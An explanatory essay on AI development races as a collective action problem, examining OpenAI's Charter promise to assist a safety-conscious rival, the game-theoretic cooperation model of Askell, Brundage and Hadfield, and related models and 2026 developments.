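# The AI race as a collective action problem: the OpenAI Charter and the cooperation paper of Askell, Brundage and Hadfield

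## Why competing AI companies might invest too little in safety

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence. Even a careful company that is willing to spend another six months testing a system may skip the tests because it expects its rivals not to wait, and its rivals may reason the same way. Appeals to any one company's conscience then achieve little, because each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

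Two early documents on this problem came out of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company will no longer do so. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in a policy paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that competition can push AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like.

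The "goal" in the Charter is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that only reads X-rays does not qualify, even if it reads them better than any radiologist. One that could also run the hospital's purchasing, write its software and do its accounts without supervision would come closer. Askell and colleagues consider a broader category, which includes any privately built AI that could have a large social or economic effect.

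Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call their standard for such systems responsible development. A company meets it if most people would consider the system's risks tolerable, given how bad the harm could be, and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. A self-driving car that is safe but untested doesn't meet the standard, because there isn't enough evidence that it is safe. In practice, a company has to test its system, study the system's social effects before release, and be willing to delay or abandon the project.

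Safety work costs money. It can also reduce performance, as when a maker limits a self-driving car's speed, or revenue, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. The delay it causes matters most for the argument, because the first company to enter a market gains benefits that economists call first-mover advantage. An early company can patent its inventions, sign up customers who later find it a nuisance to switch, and hire scarce researchers before its competitors do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds some sources of this advantage that are particular to today's AI. Users' conversations supply data for improving the model, a better model helps its owner program the next one, and an assistant that has learned someone's habits is hard to give up.

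### Why safety normally pays, and why it may pay less in AI

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people would not pay much for. Buyers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make manufacturers compensate the injured, and regulators fine manufacturers or keep their products off the market. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has selfish reasons to be careful. But these incentives work only if both buyers and the company know roughly how safe the product is.

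Askell and colleagues doubt that either condition holds well for AI. Customers cannot easily judge a complex machine learning model from outside, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is risky if some failures are irreversible. Developers cannot judge their models much better, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company may also skip a necessary precaution in good faith. A regulator with the same gaps in knowledge may be too strict or too lax.

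An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 for a brake problem, the people at risk included pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing from Volkswagen. AI also puts many bystanders at risk. For example, when a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its biases. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on one company. Others could be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, so the threat of a lawsuit would no longer deter companies from risking them.

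Regulation could push companies to invest more in safety, but Askell and colleagues expected good rules to be hard to write. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, companies can move to a more lenient country, and rules made in reaction to accidents may come too late. Finally, they suggest that if one system leaps years ahead of everything else, its owner may gain so much that customers' opinions hardly matter, and a court may be unable to enforce a judgment. They present such a leap as a hypothesis and add that steady but very fast progress could have a similar effect.

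Parts of this account are out of date. In 2019 little regulation was aimed at AI, but California's SB 53 now makes developers disclose certain safety information. The Civitas Institute, a think tank that favors a competitive AI market, argues that such laws and published research on how models behave are improving buyers' knowledge. That is a fair reply to the point about customers, but better-informed buyers do less to protect the defendant or the pedestrian, who has no say in the purchase.

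### What competition adds

Weak incentives to invest in safety would be a problem even if there were only one AI company, but Askell and colleagues mainly argue that competition makes the problem worse. A profit-seeking company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, such as in faster development. If coming first earns more than coming second, a close rival makes faster development more profitable, so the company spends less on safety.

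When one company cuts back on safety to gain ground, its rival expects to place lower in the race and cuts back too, which gives the first company a reason to cut again. Askell and colleagues suggest that this race to the bottom could continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner. Because the cuts cancel out, every company ends up with about the same chance of winning as before, but the winning system is more dangerous.

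This is called a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Pollution is a familiar example: each factory saves money by dumping waste in the river that all of them draw water from. Under the textbook definition, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each company believe it would gain, given what it expects of the others. Their definition therefore also covers companies that would gladly cooperate if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

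Some company leaders describe themselves this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". A leader with no intention of slowing down could easily make the same statements.

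There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), about 340 participants played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but players' choices did not differ significantly between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. These findings are suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for these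 patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and the players were individuals risking their own payoffs.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that older industries have had time to develop regulation, lawsuits and wary buyers, which make companies bear the cost of their failures and keep safety at a level the public accepts. On this view, racing is harmless, or at least tolerable, when there is a decent minimum level of safety, and the problem with AI is that it lacks one. They concede in a footnote that pursuing a large technical lead may be a poor strategy in AI, as in other industries.

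Askell, Brundage and Hadfield don't think that companies' collective action problems always harm the public. In a price war, every seller would prefer high prices, but each undercuts the others and customers benefit. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices high. Companies in a safety race face the same kind of problem, but when they cut back on safety, the public loses protection. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to cooperate only on maintaining an acceptable level of safety, and to go on competing over research and products.

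Weak incentives and rivalry are separate causes of underinvestment in safety, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much each contributes. In Gan's simulation, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A speed rule shared by all three lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 percent. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap between the two cases, and harm to others that the companies ignore accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, competition's share falls to 44 percent. These figures only illustrate a mechanism, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and set how much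 the companies value the prize so that they would race at the speed he had assumed.

### The earlier model: Racing to the Precipice

Askell and colleagues' account of the race to the bottom draws on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

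A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so skill decides the race when μ is large, and cutting corners on safety decides it when μ is small.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then pick the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth *se*, for a gain of ε*se*/μ. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting where gain and price are equal:

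*s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if μ is at least *en*.

More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risks than strong ones. With public information, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and the leader is careful if it is well ahead but not if a rival is close behind. Putting numbers into the formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

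| Teams | Enmity *e* | Role of skill μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, while adding teams usually increases it. The last two rows show an exception. When capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent, because the winner of a larger field is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. Armstrong and colleagues also state in their abstract that danger grows with how much the teams know. In the model, it is indeed always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but public information can be safer than private information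 when skill matters little and enmity is low, as the fourth row shows.

The information result also depends on the assumption that the team with the top score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck play a part, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. They found public information less risky than private except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals compete less hard when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. This bears on the 2019 paper, which proposes more openness between companies as one remedy. However, the teams in these models reveal how capable they are, while Askell and colleagues had in mind something closer to revealing how careful they are.

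The finding about the number of companies has held up better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. In their model, once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This is worse than the outcome Askell and colleagues described, in which winning is still barely worthwhile.

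### When the argument applies

Askell and colleagues say they are analyzing pessimistic scenarios. Their argument depends on at least a moderate first-mover advantage, several companies competing to stay ahead, and no entrenched leader. It does not require the race to have an end, since a company can face the same pressure in a race that continues indefinitely.

First-mover advantage is the condition most open to doubt. Latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield cite work suggesting that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of being early. Choi and colleagues model two companies deciding when to release an AI product. In their model, a strong first-mover advantage produces a race to the bottom. But a company can also learn whether its own technology is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so at higher levels of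 risk each may wait for the other to release first. Fewer companies then release early than would maximize their joint profit.

No AI company seems to have an entrenched lead so far. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of model capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top spot for about a year after March 2023 and that no later model had led for much more than three months. If the argument is right, such short leads make companies more likely to underinvest in safety, because a company far in front has less reason to trade safety for speed.

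Even when all these conditions hold, companies won't necessarily race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two profit-seeking companies that share the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the companies hold back so that safety work can keep up. In between, either can happen, depending on the companies' expectations. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

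Most of this reasoning assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues adopt this assumption as a worst case but say they do not find it plausible, because people run these companies and many employees care what their products do. They also warn that the assumption "can be self-fulfilling". If a company believes its rivals care only about profit, it will expect them to cut corners, so it will cut corners too.

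Askell, Brundage and Hadfield are less convincing when they add that motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how AGI affects society, which is a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with money. In the terms of the 2013 model, even a well-intentioned team has high enmity if it is convinced that only it can be trusted with AGI, and high enmity lowers safety.

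## The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. As an example, it said it might act when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

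The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025) calls this promise the Assist Clause in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. It is a strange promise for a company to make, but it follows from OpenAI's stated purpose. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urges that OpenAI stay bound to its nonprofit purpose, quotes a blunter remark by Greg Brockman, the company's president, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In the 2013 model, a team that really thinks this way has an enmity near zero, at least toward rivals it trusts.

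### What the wording covers

The promise is much narrower than an offer to slow down. OpenAI may compete as hard as it likes until a rival is close to building AGI, and the promise doesn't cover rivals that OpenAI considers reckless. If a careless company were about to build AGI, OpenAI would presumably try to get there first, so the promise wouldn't slow the race in which haste is most dangerous.

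The suggested trigger is a compromise between acting too early and acting too late. Suppose OpenAI could perfectly estimate a rival's odds of building AGI within two years, and stepped aside as soon as they passed 50 percent. In almost half of such cases, the rival would not build AGI in that time, and OpenAI would have given up its business for a project that was late or had failed. If OpenAI waited for 90 percent, it would make this mistake less often, but the two companies might by then have raced through most of the dangerous final stage of development.

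Some of the wording is ambiguous. "Success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. The condition that a rival comes close "before we do" also has two readings. The promise might apply whenever a rival looks likely to finish first, even by a week. Or it might apply only if the rival comes close while OpenAI is still some way off. On the second reading, the promise would never apply when the two companies are level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

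OpenAI could "stop competing" by withdrawing its products from sale or by ending all work on more capable models. Ending the work matters more for safety, because a company can leave the market and still race toward AGI in private. OpenAI could "start assisting" by lending the rival safety researchers, handing over computing power, or merging with it. Felstead points out that OpenAI can stop on its own but needs the rival's agreement to assist, and that such an agreement between competitors could break competition law. The rival might also refuse, because it would have to let a competitor's staff see its most valuable secrets and may not want help from people it distrusts.

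### Whether a withdrawal would make the race safer

A close rival pushes the leader to cut safety, so a runner-up that drops out should give the leader time to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can be used to estimate roughly how much one withdrawal helps. If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), and the role of skill is μ = 2, then each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 2/*n* and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With five teams, that chance is 60 percent. One withdrawal lowers it to 50 percent, a second to 33 percent and a third to zero. In this example, a single company's withdrawal reduces the risk, but each further withdrawal reduces it more than the one before, and OpenAI could promise only its own.

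This calculation leaves out OpenAI's assistance to the leader, which may matter more. In the model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on its margin over the next team. If OpenAI were second and another company a close third, OpenAI's departure would barely change that margin. Giving the leader OpenAI's researchers and computers would widen it.

The leader also has to expect OpenAI to withdraw. Companies decide how much to spend on safety long before they finish a system, and a leader that expects OpenAI to race to the end will spend less on safety now. A surprise withdrawal would ease the pressure only in the last stretch of development. For the promise to work earlier, a rival would need to know that it qualifies, know roughly when OpenAI would act, and believe that OpenAI would follow through. The Charter's wording offers little help on any of these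 points.

Even if everyone believed the promise, it would give careful companies one more reason to hurry, because OpenAI would help whichever careful project came close to AGI first.

Directly after making this promise in the Charter, OpenAI claims that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The two positions are consistent in principle, since OpenAI can try to lead and help if someone else leads instead. A company at the cutting edge can also help more than one that has fallen behind. But until OpenAI withdraws, it is the kind of close competitor that makes others rush, and if it always keeps up with the leader, it may never have to withdraw.

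### Who decides, and who could enforce it

OpenAI did not define a value-aligned or safety-conscious project, and it gave the two-year trigger only as an example of what a typical condition "might be". Felstead mentions the worry that the company could move the goalposts, but thinks the more basic problem is that "no goalposts exist".

Part of this gap would be easy to fill. A year after the Charter appeared, Askell and colleagues defined AI development as responsible if its risks are tolerable and there is acceptable evidence that they are, and an outside auditor could apply that test to a rival. Judging a rival's values is harder, because a Chinese state laboratory and an American start-up could both test their systems thoroughly and still disagree about who should control AGI and who should benefit from it.

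AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, so OpenAI would have to guess the odds from public results or persuade the rival to show its unreleased work to a competitor before the two had any agreement.

OpenAI currently makes all of these judgments itself, and it would have to make them when it had the most to lose. It gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit research organization. To keep the promise today, it would have to disappoint many customers and investors. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is supposed to put the mission ahead of their interests. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's governance, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the board of the business.

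Outsiders could do little to enforce this promise. The Charter is a statement of principles rather than a contract, so a rival that wanted the promised help would probably have no grounds to sue. *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's founders gave the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to favor the public over investors, and a state attorney general could perhaps claim that refusing to step aside violated this duty. That case would be difficult because the attorney general would first have to show that a particular rival deserved the help.

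Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of direction shows how hard such cases are. Early in the dispute, ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) observed that Musk had little public information about the company's inner workings and had to guess at the rest. It recommended that AI companies disclose as much as publicly traded ones, including their major contracts. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026). The verdict therefore leaves open whether a promise like the assist clause binds the company.

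### From the 2018 Charter to the 2026 principles

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, and the promise came under strain about a year later, while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16* (2026), quotes an account of the talks by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to them. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

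Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, now one of its main rivals, so he is not a neutral witness. His 80 percent also seems too high, because OpenAI could still have stopped competing or lent a rival its staff without merging. But if the account is right, OpenAI gave an investor a veto over merging with a rival, the most complete form of assistance, and its staff found out only by reading the contract.

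The Charter's promise is easy to confuse with a separate agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which had nothing to do with helping a rival. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who traced that agreement through OpenAI's public statements, wrote that it appeared to end on April 27, 2026.

OpenAI was still citing the promise in 2023. Its post *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise among the features of OpenAI's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on shareholders' returns and control by a nonprofit. The post used milder wording than the Charter, describing a clause about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing them, and included no trigger. OpenAI has since given up the cap on returns, in the October 2025 restructuring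 that Mowshowitz also discusses.

The same post contained another idea that has lasted better. OpenAI thought it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and suggested that the most advanced of them might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. Under such an agreement, every company would slow down a little, but none would have to stop competing.

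In *Our principles*, dated April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentioned neither the Charter nor the promise to step aside. He did write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

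In some respects this covers more than the assist clause did. It could apply while OpenAI is in the lead, it could involve several rivals at once, and it does not depend on OpenAI approving of anyone's values. But in 2018 OpenAI committed itself to act under certain conditions, however vague, while in 2026 its chief executive only predicted that it would need to cooperate at some point and gave no conditions.

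The change also reflects a different fear, that power will become concentrated. If the assist clause worked as intended, two leading developers would be working on a single project. Altman's first principle in 2026 is to resist the concentration of power. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

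This objection to the clause is convenient for a company that wants to keep competing, but it is also serious. When rivals combine, they have one less reason to cut corners, but they no longer act as a check on whoever runs the combined project. OpenAI promised in the Charter to avoid unduly concentrating power, and did not explain how that fitted with helping one project finish first.

Whether OpenAI has dropped the promise is less clear than the press coverage suggested. Desmarais wrote that the company would no longer step aside, but she based this on comparing the 2018 and 2026 documents and cited no announcement that the Charter had lapsed. On June 24, 2026, OpenAI's Charter page still included the promise and the statement that the Charter would guide the company throughout the development of AGI. Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) had said in its public policy agenda that the five April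 principles guide its work. So for at least eight weeks, the company had two sets of principles on its website, only one of which included the promise. Altman had pledged in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he did not say whether the new ones replaced the old.

### Whether the moment has come

The argument that OpenAI should already have acted on this promise draws on a June 2025 blog post about superintelligence, in which Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz write that, under the Charter, this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others. Mowshowitz calls their passage a good summary of how Altman's position shifted. The argument is reasonable, because if the takeoff has started, it is hard to see why AGI development would not count as "late-stage."

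However, Altman was describing AI progress in general, and the promise depends on a rival's progress. If OpenAI itself is about to succeed, the promise does not require it to stop competing.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a qualifying rival. Some of its founders had fought to preserve the clause, it presents itself as a company devoted to reliable AI, and Desmarais put its value in April 2026 at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic could also meet the suggested trigger without being ahead of OpenAI, because the trigger concerns only the rival's chance of success. If AGI is near and the two companies are about level, each may have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years.

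The best reply is that OpenAI's promise applies to a project that comes close "before we do". No AI company seems to have an entrenched lead, so OpenAI can fairly say that nobody is clearly in front. It could also dispute that Anthropic is safe enough to deserve the help, and neither side could prove its case without an agreed standard. This reply seems to fit the text better than the argument for acting now. Under this reading, though, OpenAI has the best excuse to keep competing when the race is close, which is when withdrawing would do the most good.

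OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, the directors approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (2023), citing a person with direct knowledge. Any connection between the approach and the Charter is a guess. A merger is one way to assist a rival, but a board that has just dismissed its chief executive has other reasons to look for a partner. Two years later, Felstead still listed whether OpenAI had made any agreement under the clause as an open question.

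## The 2019 model: five factors that make cooperation rational

Under its promise, OpenAI would give up the race for everyone's benefit. Askell and colleagues looked for conditions under which two rivals would both keep up their safety work out of self-interest. Their model is a small table from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Two companies each choose once. Cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defecting means falling short of it. Company 1's payoff depends on both choices:

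| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Company 1 defects | *c* | *d* |

*b* is a company's payoff when it is careful and its rival cuts corners, and *c* is its payoff when it cuts corners and its rival is careful. The payoffs can include anything the company's leaders value, not just money.

Let *p* be the probability, in Company 1's opinion, that Company 2 will cooperate. Cooperating then earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and defecting earns *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Cooperation is rational if

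*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Raising *a* or *b* increases the left side, and lowering *c* or *d* reduces the right. A higher *p* usually helps too. This gives the five factors:

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | higher *p* | A company can see its rival's safety tests |
| Shared Upside | higher *a* | Customers pay more because the whole industry has a good safety record |
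| Low Exposure | higher *b* | The company that comes second still has a good business |
| Low Advantage | lower *c* | A court makes a company pay for the harm its rushed product does |
| Shared Downside | lower *d* | Customers abandon an industry with frequent accidents |

Footnote 43 of the paper mistakenly swaps *b* and *c*, which would mean that companies become more cooperative when they gain more from cheating. The paper's inequality and main list are correct.

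### How much trust is enough

The inequality can be rearranged as *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). Suppose that *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, so a company does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Cooperation is then rational if *p* is above a trust threshold:

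*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

If *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, the threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to cooperate expects 6 from cooperating and 6.4 from defecting, so it defects. If its rival reasons the same way, both defect and each gets 4 instead of the 10 each would have got if both had cooperated.

More trust would solve this, but so would a modest change in any one payoff. Raising *a* to 12 or *b* to 2, or lowering *c* to 6 or *d* to 2, lowers the threshold to one-half, so the same company, still at 60 percent trust, now cooperates. Lowering *d* is the riskiest of these changes, because it leaves the companies worse off if they defect anyway.

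If *c* is 12 instead of 8, a company gains most by cutting corners while its rival is careful, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 12 rather than 10 if the rival cooperates, and 4 rather than 0 if the rival defects. No amount of trust makes cooperation rational, because even a company certain its rival will cooperate earns more by defecting.

A penalty on defection can change this, but in this example it has to exceed 2 to have any effect. With a penalty of 1, a company could still earn 11 by betraying a careful rival. If every defector loses 3, then *c* = 9 and *d* = 1, which makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold of one-half. Above 4, cooperating is best whatever the rival does, so the companies no longer need to trust each other.

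*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from betraying a cooperator (*c* − *a*), and fear is the loss from being the only one to cooperate (*d* − *b*). Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have both motives, while those in a stag hunt have only fear, which reassurance can remove.

Greed without fear produces the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The prisoner's dilemma above turns into chicken if mutual defection becomes disastrous, say *d* = −2. A company then cooperates only if it thinks its rival has less than a 50 percent chance of cooperating, so trusting its rival more makes it more likely to defect. Askell and colleagues mention this exception only in footnotes, but it matters for AI because a race in which everyone cuts corners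 could well be the worst outcome for every company.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield take the textbook definition of a collective action problem from the social theorist Jon Elster, but loosen it to include stag hunts. The strict definition requires defecting to be the better choice "regardless of what others do", which would exclude the first example, because a company that fully trusted its rival would cooperate. Yet at 60 percent trust both companies defect and lose 6 each, which is the kind of failure the paper is about.

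They are not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere they write that a race to the bottom has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither company would want to change on its own. That is true of a prisoner's dilemma played once, but a stag hunt has two equilibria, and both companies cooperate in one of them.

### Repeated play and spirals of trust

Real companies face each other many times. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above, with *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, has a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round, so that it lasts two rounds on average. A company can always defect, or it can start by cooperating and defect for good once its rival has defected. Two companies that follow the second plan expect 20 each. A company that always defects against such a rival expects 16, with 12 from the first round and 4 from later rounds. If both always defect, each expects 8. A company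 that follows the second plan against a rival that always defects expects 4. These totals make the repeated game a stag hunt with a threshold of one-half.

Askell and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic and conclude that one-shot games probably make the problem look worse than it is. But repetition only helps if there is a next round, and they acknowledge that very fast AI progress may make development more like a single game. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a company that expects to win outright, so repetition probably helps least in the last stage before AGI, the stage that worried OpenAI in its Charter.

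A company's loss of trust in its rival can also make the rival trust it less. Suppose two companies each prefer to cooperate only if the chance of the other cooperating is above two-thirds, and both put that chance at 70 percent. One of them then releases a product early for an innocent reason, and its rival lowers its estimate to 65 percent and now prefers to defect. Once the first company realizes this, it has no reason to cooperate either. Trust can grow in the same way, since a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back. Citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod, Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness, so that one mistake or misreading does not lead both companies to stop cooperating.

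Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge three simplifications in their model. Companies can choose among many levels of investment in safety, not just two. They may defect unintentionally because they fail to foresee the effects of cutting safety. They also cannot always tell whether a rival has kept an agreement, especially a vague one.

The last of these seems the most serious, because both retaliation and forgiveness depend on seeing what the rival did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies facing a moderate risk can keep pacing only if they see each other's progress soon enough. When the risk is high, they can keep pacing however long the delay, because racing ahead is too dangerous even for a company that nobody is watching.

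### Which game describes AI

Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race would be a collective action problem at all, and later writers disagree about which game it resembles. The remedy depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, while in a stag hunt it may be enough to reassure each company that the others will cooperate. If racing is bad even for a company that races alone, the companies only have to understand that.

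A simple example by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts can produce all three. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology, at a cost of 1. Cooperating means not building. If only one builds, it takes the other's property, worth 10. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. Grace works out the cases where that chance is 0, 50 and 100 percent, and the 75 percent row follows from the same rules.

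| Chance of disaster | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 0 | −10 | −1 | −6 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 75% | 0 | −10 | −6 | −8.5 | Stag hunt | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | −10 | −11 | −11 | No dilemma | None |

The case for calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is strongest if the risk is low and the prize is large. A company whose rivals have all paused could take the whole market, so their restraint makes racing more tempting. The same logic applies to countries. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes an argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

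With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. The median machine learning researcher in surveys she cites put the chance of AI causing human extinction at only 5 to 10 percent. But her example treats a disaster as no worse than losing to the rival. If a disaster cost each player 100 instead of 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma only below about 8 percent. So people who agree on the chance of disaster can still disagree about whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma if they disagree about how much worse extinction is than losing.

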